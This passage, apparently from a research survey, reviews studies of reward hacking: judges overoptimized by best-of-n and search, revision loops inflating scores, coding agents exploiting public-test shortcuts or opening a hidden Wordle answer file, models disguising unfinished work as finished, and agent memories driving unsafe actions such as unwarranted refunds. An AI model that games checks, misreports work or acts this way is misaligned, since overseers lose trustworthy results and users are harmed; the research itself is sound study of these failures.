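Sharing weights can also spread damage, because questions that settle early keep affecting the model's answers to the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies many problems trained together on majority votes and derives a size threshold for a collapse caused by the coupling between them. Hwang and colleagues found that when 64 questions shared weights, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing.

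The account that fits a deployed system depends partly on its training data. A loop that trains on thousands of varied requests, once each, resembles Wilson and colleagues' setting. If the loop instead repeats the same 30 questions 80 times, errors specific to each question can build up. Even varied requests offer little protection against a mistake shared across them, such as assuming that every town's water report uses litres.

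### Improving without new information

The loop computes its votes from the model's own rollouts, so the votes cannot contain information about the right answer that the model and the questions lack. Training on the votes may still improve the answers, because a model that can use a method may fail to apply it to a particular problem, and training on related problems may make it apply the method more reliably.

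Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a general theory of such gains in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They describe several methods that work without outside feedback as a search for jointly predictable answers, meaning that knowing some makes the others easier to predict. If a model says that 7 × 8 is 56 but that 56 ÷ 7 is 9, the two answers conflict, and its other arithmetic answers can indicate which one to change. Voting on each question separately does not involve that comparison.

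Qiu and colleagues study a family of methods that favour simpler patterns of answers. They prove that, within this family, using a pretrained model to define simplicity optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The theorem concerns semi-supervised learning, where only some examples have labels. It gives a reason to expect coherence to help, but the bound can be low, and consistent answers can still be wrong, as when an assistant wrongly assumes that every volume is in litres.

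The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a proposal that progress can continue over many rounds only if the learnable information in the data a system generates for itself increases with each iteration. Majority voting on a fixed question has trouble meeting this condition, because once every rollout agrees, they all earn the same reward and the model can learn nothing more from comparing them.

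### What an outside check changes

The majority argument doesn't apply to an outside check, because the reward doesn't depend on how popular an answer is. The update formula is the same, except that p is now the probability of passing the check. If the check makes no errors and 5% of rollouts are right, the exact solution with β = 1 raises that share to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89% over five rounds. A majority vote would have driven the share toward zero if a wrong answer was more common.

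The model still has to find a right answer before training can reinforce it. With 64 rollouts, it finds at least one 96% of the time if 5% of its attempts are right, but only 0.6% of the time if one in 10,000 is. Finding an answer can take much more work than checking it. In Countdown, a puzzle that He and colleagues use, the solver writes an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Four numbers, each used once, allow 7,680 expressions if every order and bracketing counts separately, but checking one expression takes three operations.

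Training against an incomplete check reinforces every output that passes, including wrong ones. Suppose 2% of a model's programs solve a task and another 1% pass the tests only because they contain the expected outputs. Both kinds get the same test results, so training multiplies their shares by the same factor. In the limit, two-thirds of the programs solve the task and one-third only contain the expected outputs.

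A check written by a language model can also repeat the error it is meant to catch. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a model turn each rollout's reasoning into a short program and run it. If the result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets extra votes. This catches arithmetic slips, but a program that copies the assumption about litres will confirm the wrong total. If 90% of the right rollouts and 70% of the wrong ones pass in the council's case, 36% of all rollouts are right and pass, while 42% are wrong and pass, so the wrong answer still wins however many extra votes each pass is worth.

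He and colleagues also had a model check its own Countdown solutions. Partway through training, the model found solutions that fooled the check, and its verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising. The smaller of the two base models learned with one wording of the checking instructions but not with another, although the arithmetic was equally easy to verify with both.

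## Experiments with sampling and search steered by a learned judge

To find the hacking threshold, an experimenter needs a true score for every output the judge might select. Human ratings would cost too much with thousands of drafts per request, so researchers often use a stronger model's ratings instead.

### A model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model then served as the judge in best-of-n, and the gold model scored the answers that judge selected.

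As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, closely following the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the gold score starts at zero. α sets how steeply the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it curves downward. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, it takes many more drafts to lose the gain than to reach the peak. If the score peaked at 16 drafts, it would return to zero at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

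β shrank smoothly as the judge grew, so larger judges held up better under selection. Training data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times didn't help, but four times as many comparisons did. Enlarging the model that wrote the answers hardly moved the peak: with 6 billion parameters, it came at almost the same KL divergence as with 1.2 billion.

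Normally distributed errors in the judge's scores would not cause this fall if they were unrelated to answer quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge will keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer improves them.

### What a gold scorer leaves open

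These experiments show that selecting outputs with an approximation of a gold scorer can lower the gold scorer's own ratings. They do not test whether people would agree with the gold scorer, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation.

The gap could bias the results in either direction. The gold scorer and the judges are language models of the same family, and the judges were trained on the gold scorer's labels, so both may overrate exact-looking figures. In that case, the gold score rises while the council gets worse reports, and the experiment understates the hacking. But the gold scorer was also trained on ordinary answers, so it may wrongly mark down an answer as unusual as the best of 60,000. If it does, the experiment overstates the hacking.

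Testing on questions with known answers avoids this problem because it doesn't require a gold scorer. Yu, Wu and Block drew up to 512 solutions per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and had an open reward model pick one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 solutions, so the rise and fall is not just an artefact of gold scorers. The number of solutions at which accuracy peaks is much less likely to carry over to other setups, since it depends on the judge and model.

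Gao and colleagues also advise against extrapolating their results to models that can deliberately manipulate the judge, which their GPT-3 models could not do. Today's models are far more capable than those.

### Searching step by step

Best-of-n spends as much computation on a solution that went wrong in its first line as on a good one. *Beam search* is meant to avoid this by scoring unfinished solutions. The model writes, for example, 64 candidate first steps, and the judge scores them and keeps the best eight. The model then writes eight continuations of each, which makes 64 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the surviving solutions are complete.

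*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes the same number of complete solutions independently. The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The judge was either a process reward model or a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. A problem counted as solved if at least one complete solution was right.

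Search did better than repeated sampling when each produced one solution, but worse when each produced many. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution, was behind at 16, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with a value model at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Comparing the methods by number of solutions favors search, which generates eight candidate steps for every one it keeps. With equal compute, repeated sampling would overtake search sooner.

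The table shows how far search led repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. In the last two rows, the training data contained no problems at the level tested.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
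| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The relative performance of search falls most on the hard and unfamiliar problems where an operator would most want it to help.

### How search discards a good solution

Suppose two of the 64 candidates could still lead to the right answer, and the judge ranks them ninth and twentieth. Search keeps only the top eight, so it discards both. Every solution it then produces will be wrong, however well the judge scores the remaining steps. Repeated sampling can't fail this way because it never discards candidates.

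Yu, Li and Wang checked how often this happens by completing each partial solution several times and seeing whether any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with a value model, search had discarded every workable candidate at some step. In the rest, the model had failed to write a workable candidate. They also gave the judge up to 256 candidate first steps to choose from. More problems then had at least one workable candidate, but the judge kept one only slightly more often, and sometimes less often.

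Even a small risk that the judge will discard every workable candidate at a step adds up over a long solution. If the judge keeps at least one 95% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, the search still has a workable candidate after ten steps 60% of the time, and after thirty steps only 21% of the time. Hard problems tend to need more steps and have fewer workable candidates at each step. Yu, Li and Wang found that failures concentrate where workable candidates are rare.

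On every benchmark, search kept a workable candidate more often when it relied less on the judge and picked survivors partly at random. On unfamiliar problems, the most random setting, which came closest to ignoring the judge's scores, raised the rate of keeping a workable candidate by 11.2 points. The gain was only 1.6 points on GSM8K, where the judge was more reliable.

Repeated sampling counts as a success if any answer in the batch is right, but someone or something still has to recognise that answer. A proof checker can do that for a theorem. If the council's assistant wrote 32 water reports, it would need its judge again to choose among them, which would be best-of-n with all its problems, so these results don't mean that it should simply write more reports. Yu, Li and Wang did not test larger judges or more training data, either of which might reduce the failures.

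### Tuning the amount of selection

HedgeTune, the stopping method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, starts from a sample of outputs that have both a judge's score and a true score. It converts the judge's scores to percentiles and estimates how true quality varies with percentile. It then solves for the n at which a slight increase in n would leave expected quality unchanged. In the earlier worked example, where the top 5% of outputs were worthless, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to the correct threshold of 4. The same procedure can set λ in soft best-of-n. HedgeTune assumes, following the paper's theorem, that expected quality changes direction at most once.

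The main test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, 44-million-parameter judges and a gold scorer called AlpacaRM, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When optimizing against a judge led to hacking, the tuned settings reached the peak gold score and avoided the later drop. When a judge's scores conflicted with the gold scorer's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which gives the judge no weight. In a synthetic test on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, the researchers reversed the judge's ranking of its top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more drafts, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

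HedgeTune can miss flaws too rare to appear in its sample. An operator would also have to repeat the calibration whenever the requests changed enough to alter how scores relate to quality.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block's method, *caution*, detects suspicious outputs without using true scores. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses, and its predictions are worse on unusual ones. The system subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the reward model's score and sends the response with the highest result.

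They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems but also tested it on MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) and BigBench-Hard (a varied set of reasoning tasks). Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Judge alone | Judge with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
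| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall in accuracy and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, dropping the judge and sending the most familiar-looking response worked best. An operator without known answers couldn't tell which situation applied. The size of the penalty also matters. With 512 solutions on GSM8K, accuracy was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% at a weight of 0.8.

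The method assumes that unfamiliar responses are the ones the judge misjudges. In one example, the judge ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu, Wu and Block think the small network probably reacted to the solution's missing answer format. Part of the gain may therefore come from favouring properly formatted answers, which would help less with a report that presents invented figures in ordinary tables.

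### Backtracking

Beam search cannot return to a candidate it has discarded. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies search that can undo its steps and is guided by a judge that estimates the value of unfinished text.

A simple way to use such a judge is to pick each next piece of text with probability proportional to the model's own probability times the judge's estimate. Small errors in the judge's estimates then accumulate. Suppose the task is to write a random string of the letters "a", "b" and "c" that never uses "c", and the judge overrates any string ending in "a" by 10%. The system picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 238 extra "a"s, nearly five times the usual random variation.

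VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, sometimes erases the last piece of text instead of adding another. The probability of erasing rises with the judge's estimate for the current text. If the judge overrates a partial output, VGB enters it too often but also backs out of it more often, and the two effects cancel.

The strongest guarantee assumes that every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth and that the finished output can be checked exactly. Then the distribution of finished outputs converges to the intended one at any length. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the length, and a refinement could reduce this to the square. Without the exact final check, the distribution can't converge fully, but errors no longer build up with length.

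The tests were small. They included writing balanced strings of brackets, sentences without the letter e, and test cases for a Python function. A model with half a billion parameters wrote the test cases. On that task, backtracking cut the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from about 92 to 70 and made little difference to two other measures. This supports the theory about accumulating errors, but it's weak evidence that backtracking would correct a long chain of reasoning.

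### Agents that choose among attempts

An agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, as easily as a model can discard a sentence it has generated. Selection for agents therefore usually happens either among complete attempts, each run in its own copy of the environment, or among proposed actions before the agent takes one.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which judges chose one of eight complete attempts on four benchmarks that involve tools, shopping and customer service. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent, picking at random succeeded 54.7% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 67.5%. Selection by three trained reward models succeeded between 52.2% and 54.9% of the time, at best 0.2 percentage points better than picking at random.

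Oh and colleagues' own score did better, at 62.1%. It compares how likely each of the agent's actions is under the final model and under a version from before reinforcement learning, and counts an increase as a sign of progress. They chose the rule for combining these comparisons separately for each task, which probably inflates the result, although they report that a single rule for all tasks also beat the alternatives.

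A judge trained to evaluate agents can choose among their attempts much better than chance. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on annotated agent failures. Choosing among several attempts per task, Scout reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 78.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger general model, reached 84.3% and 75.8% when choosing from the same attempts. Scout's lead was larger on command-line tasks, which also made up most of its training attempts.

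Running several complete attempts is often impractical on a user's own computer. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, instead had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn and a second model choose which to carry out. Success on command-line tasks rose by 5–10%. However, the choosing models solve about 82% and 88% of these tasks on their own, compared with 47% and 73% for the proposing models, so part of the gain may come from the stronger models' knowledge.

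The clearest recent case of hacking in action selection comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm up to 75 possible movements at each decision. The judge was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, such as 10 centimetres of noise in the positions of objects. The same simulator without the errors served as the ground truth.

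Across all 60 test cases, increasing the number of options from one to 75 raised safe completion of the task from 43.8% to 47.0% with a faulty judge, compared with 49.8% under an error-free judge. In some groups, however, more options reduced safe completion. On the hardest tasks near people, with a judge that overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, it fell from 82% with 30 options to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups because they showed more hacking, and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

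The most useful finding from these experiments is that more unsafe movements passed a safety filter when the search had more options. The filter accepted only movements the judge predicted to be safe. In a test on recorded decisions, the number of unsafe movements that passed rose from 95 to 161 as the options per decision went from 5 to 75, because the search had more chances to find movements whose danger the judge missed. Soft best-of-n raised safe completion by about four points for two of the three kinds of error and by about one point for position noise, though gains of this size could be partly due to chance.

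### Whether stronger judges remove the threshold

The 2022 experiments suggest that better judges delay the decline in gold score. Larger judges had a smaller β, which for a given α means the score peaks after more optimization, but the fitted curve still eventually falls for any β above zero. The largest judge was only half the size of the gold scorer.

Experiments that train a model's weights against a judge give similar results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges with a reference panel. It reports that the weaker judge agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, and that its scores rose sharply in training while the panel's levelled off. The stronger judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and its scores stayed close to the panel's. The panel still rejected 15–28% of the criteria that the stronger judge had newly credited, but that share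 showed no upward trend.

In the agent experiments, Bhandari and colleagues stopped at eight options, as did Oh and colleagues on their four benchmarks, and the Scout comparison used a fixed set of attempts, so none of these tests could reveal a threshold at 100 attempts. Oh and colleagues also used their score to choose among 128 attempts at two simple puzzle games, where it still beat a random pick, but that is weak evidence about longer and messier work. The results so far support using stronger and better-targeted judges at small n, but they give an operator little reason to assume that the same judge is safe at large n.

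## Experiments in which an agent revises its work or its memory to raise a score

Best-of-n and search choose among outputs the model would have produced without feedback. An agent that revises its work writes each new version with the judge's comments and scores in its prompt, so it can move directly toward outputs the judge scores highly, even ones the original model would rarely have written. Researchers call the resulting failure *in-context reward hacking* because the change happens in the model's context (the text it reads), not its weights.

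### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues tested a loop in which one copy of a model (the judge) graded an essay and suggested changes, and another copy (the author) rewrote it. They started with 23 college application essays written by people in 2019 or earlier. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 on every criterion and on overall quality. They ran five rounds with GPT-3.5 in both roles, then five with GPT-4 in both.

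To measure the true reward, the researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each version of an essay, using the judge's rubric. No rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions, so nobody could raise a grade just because a later draft looked better than an earlier one.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and levelled off well above the raters' scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which the judge's and raters' scores both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the raters' scores either stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds.

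To test whether GPT-3.5 was simply a poor judge of essays, Pan and colleagues had another copy of the model grade the same essays with the same rubric, but without the conversation that had produced them. This copy's scores stayed close to the human ones. Since the two judges had the same weights and instructions, something in the conversation must have inflated the first judge's grades.

The control doesn't show what in the conversation raised the grades. The judge's earlier scores, its suggestions and the author's attempts to follow them could each have done so. The fresh judge also never guided a revision. If it had, the essays might have drifted toward its weaknesses too. The result is therefore better evidence for having a fresh copy check the finished essay than for having one guide the revisions.

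Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of revisions per model. With GPT-3.5, a clear gap opened between the judge's scores and the raters' scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The length of the history can't explain this, because the pair that saw one round each had less to read than the mismatched pairs. The researchers suspect that two copies of one model, reading the same history, come to misread the rubric in the same way. But each combination had only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a modest gap in the mismatched pairs.

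GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the effect. Its scores were still too high, but the raters' scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. This is consistent with stronger models hacking less, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old.

A concurrent 2024 study, whose lead author is also named Pan, found a different problem. In an experiment with simulated readers, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. This could happen even if the score measured engagement accurately, because it left out toxicity. A fresh judge with the same instructions would miss the harm, so someone has to add toxicity to the criteria.

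### What newer models do when they revise

*RefineBench* (2025), a later study that covers parts of the essay experiment, asked 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve their own answers over five turns without being told what was wrong. Most barely improved. The scores of proprietary reasoning models changed by between −0.8% and +2.6%, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1%. Revision helped substantially when the researchers pointed out which checklist items an answer had missed. The models were not revising to raise a judge's score, so the small gains don't show whether newer models would inflate one.

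*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites messages answering propaganda to raise a judge's scores for persuasiveness, emotional engagement and shareability. Two people compared 360 pairs of messages from the loop. They agreed with the judge about persuasiveness only when its scores for the two messages were far apart, and agreed weakly or not at all on the other two criteria. After the researchers revised the prompts, people could reliably tell refined messages from unrefined ones, but still couldn't distinguish messages of similar quality. A loop that accepts every small rise in score probably accepts many changes that readers don't notice.

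*Reels-RSI* (2026) describes another loop, which rewrites the program that produces short explainer videos. When a judge compared videos from the new and old programs, it preferred the new ones in all 48 comparisons that showed them second, but in only 14 of the 24 that showed them first. The latter result could easily be chance, so the overall tally of 62 out of 72 is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. On a separate 20-to-100 rubric, the new videos led by 0.8 points, which is also well within chance. *Reels-RSI* concludes that a learned judge is a useful "advisor" to such a loop but a poor "oracle".

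### Repeated attempts at a visible reward

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) let models retry a task after a low reward. Before each retry, the model saw its reward and wrote a reflection on how to do better, and its earlier attempts stayed in context. The tasks gave a high reward only for some kind of dishonesty, such as making unfinished work look finished.

On one such task, GPT-4o-mini never found the dishonest solution in 10,000 single attempts, but with reflection it found it in 2% of its series of attempts. More capable models from that period almost never found it in single attempts, but did so at rates of up to 97% with reflection. On the most serious task, which required a model to alter its own reward function, neither of the two models tested succeeded with reflection alone.

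The 10,000 single attempts make it unlikely that the effect comes just from trying more often. But each series added the reward, the record of earlier failures, and an instruction to reflect all at once. Hiding the reward while keeping everything else would have shown how much the reward contributed. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary work, because honest effort could not earn a high reward in these tasks.

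*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task they could also complete honestly. The models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, with access to a simulated file system where a hidden file contained the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games, with full memory of the earlier games in that series. They often played several games before first opening the file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened it.

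Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but there are more ordinary explanations. A model that has found the file once can find it again more easily. A series of games with one hack is also more likely to come from a model that was already prone to hacking. Whatever the cause, a safety test that stopped after one game would have missed some of this behaviour.

### Coding agents and a public test score

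*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop much like the ones people now give coding agents. The agent receives training data, a public test set and a program that scores its predictions. It is told to edit a solution, score it, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat until time runs out. The public score serves as the judge, and a test set hidden from the agent provides the ground truth.

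Each of the three tasks contains a shortcut that works only on the public test set. In the first task, which uses artificial data, the same groups appear in the training and test data, so an agent can score well by looking up each group's past average. An agent predicting water loss by district could do this without learning why pipes leak, but its method would fail in a new town. In the second task, the public test cases have near-duplicates in the training data, so the agent can copy their answers. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50% accuracy, and a score well above that comes from fitting those particular labels.

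Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents about 180 times across three dataset sizes. Two language models read the record of every run, along with its public and hidden scores, and on average classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the lookup task, 72.5% on the near-duplicate task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. The overall rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because legitimate patterns are easier to find in more data.

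In half the runs, the prompt included a rule against relying on leaked, duplicated or overlapping data. The table shows how often each agent hacked with and without this rule.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
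| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The rule lowered the average by only about six points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop. Kimi's low rate is partly an artefact, since more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In a smaller comparison, asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference to the hacking rate, which was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it.

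For six of the seven agents, another language model found signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges called hacking. Praising the shortcut counted as awareness. DeepSeek presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%.

Some of these runs reflect an unclear task more than cheating. Looking up a district's average is a good method if the council wants predictions for the same districts next year, and without the rule the prompt gives the agent no purpose beyond the score. The 54% average with the rule in place is much harder to excuse. Roth and colleagues found that telling models not to hack lowered the rate in all five they tested, though not to zero. Prohibitions may have worked better there because a hidden answer file is more clearly off limits than a modelling choice.

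BAITBENCH also has no condition in which the agent gets only one attempt. It shows that agents in a scoring loop often submit shortcuts, but not how much of this is due to the repeated scoring.

### How a memory of successes becomes an optimizer

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a bad instruction in a shared prompt or memory can spoil a whole class of later answers, whereas a bad revision in one conversation may spoil only one. It cites a production example in which a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, without making the system any more precise at finding defects. However, people can read stored text, compare versions and undo a change, which is much harder with model weights.

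Storing only highly rated work amounts to optimization even if nobody edits the prompt. Suppose the council's assistant fills 20% of its reports with exact-looking figures. The judge gives a top grade to 80% of those reports and to 20% of the others, and the assistant stores only the top-graded ones. Out of 100 reports, it stores 16 of each kind, so figure-heavy reports make up half of its memory. If each new batch copies the mix in memory and is filtered the same way, their share rises to 80% and then to 94%.

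Each round multiplies the odds of a figure-heavy report by four, because such reports are four times as likely to get a top grade. Repeated weight updates based on a majority vote compound in the same way. Real agents imitate their memories less exactly and usually keep old records, and both slow this process.

The score does not account for safety or for whether the figures are true. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when task performance determines which memories are kept, entries from successful tasks are favored regardless of how safe they are. The process also depends on agents imitating what they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that they do, and that errors in stored work spread to similar tasks as a result.

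### Agents with rated experiences

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. It reports two findings about memory that are easy to confuse.

In the first experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software repairs for three rounds and distill its experience into written strategies. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which it successfully complied rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its responses counted as neither. Nothing in the software repairs rewarded harmful code, so the change was a side effect of the memory rather than an attempt to win a judge's approval.

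Shao and colleagues call their second finding "deployment-time reward hacking". They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history led Gemini 2.5 Pro to offer reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound. Across seven models, about 72% of responses followed the pattern that had succeeded in the past, against the interests of the user or the business, compared with none when the history was left out.

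The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the cases show how agents respond to a misleading memory but not how often a loop would create one. They also ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, then suddenly began behaving unsafely. Between the last safe test and the first unsafe one, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This result comes from only one model and ten test requests.

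Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models and also tried a cautionary prompt. They reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The table averages their results over the models.

| Scenario | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with rated memory | Unsafe with memory and cautionary prompt |
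|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Unlike the average model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any scenario, with or without memory. With memory, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. Giving a capable model a memory therefore doesn't always make it unsafe, although the report doesn't establish what protected Claude. The sales figure without memory was high, whereas the earlier study's was zero, which suggests that either the models or the judging had changed.

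The cautionary prompt lowered the average in customer service by only nine points, and two models became less safe in sales. Shao and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. It cut unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4% on the written cases, and harmful compliance by the coding agent from 20.6% to 13.1%.

Neither study can show how much the ratings matter. Both compare a full memory with an empty one, and emptying the memory removes the past actions along with their ratings. An agent that copied familiar actions and ignored every rating could produce much the same result. Keeping the actions but shuffling their ratings would separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the actions.

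### Harm from harmless memories

Several studies find that safety can fall even when an agent's stored experiences contain nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models gather experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then tested how often the agents carried out harmful requests. With memories gathered in advance, the rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On one set of harmful browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

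When agents added to their memory as they worked, the rate rose early and did not return to its starting level for any model. Safety declined further in longer runs of more than 800 steps. Retrieving more memories at a time also made agents less safe.

Long prompts can disrupt a model regardless of their content, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives average rates of harmful compliance for the five models in this test.

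| Test | No memory | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household tasks | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length alone had almost no effect, so the content of the memories must be responsible. Zhao and colleagues read cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to carry out a task, but not when to refuse. In 18–39% of the household cases, however, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had become more competent at following a harmful instruction rather than more willing to follow it.

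One of this study's two memory systems uses a language model to decide whether an attempt succeeded, so the study doesn't remove the judge entirely. But a perfect judge would probably not have prevented the decline, because the memories were good advice for the tasks they came from.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied memories that had not been selected by score. They first had an office assistant work through 1,867 emails from one employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The assistant's privacy and safety violations increased over time, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive. Plotting violations against time alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that memory caused the increase.

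To avoid this, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different stages and gave each copy the same test requests. They counted a violation only if the assistant without memory had answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In a typical failure, the assistant would answer one diabetic patient with details from another's records. Violations still became more common as memory grew, and the order in which items arrived made little difference. Many of the test requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the absolute rates would overstate the risk in everyday use. With randomly chosen requests, violations were less common but still increased as memory grew.

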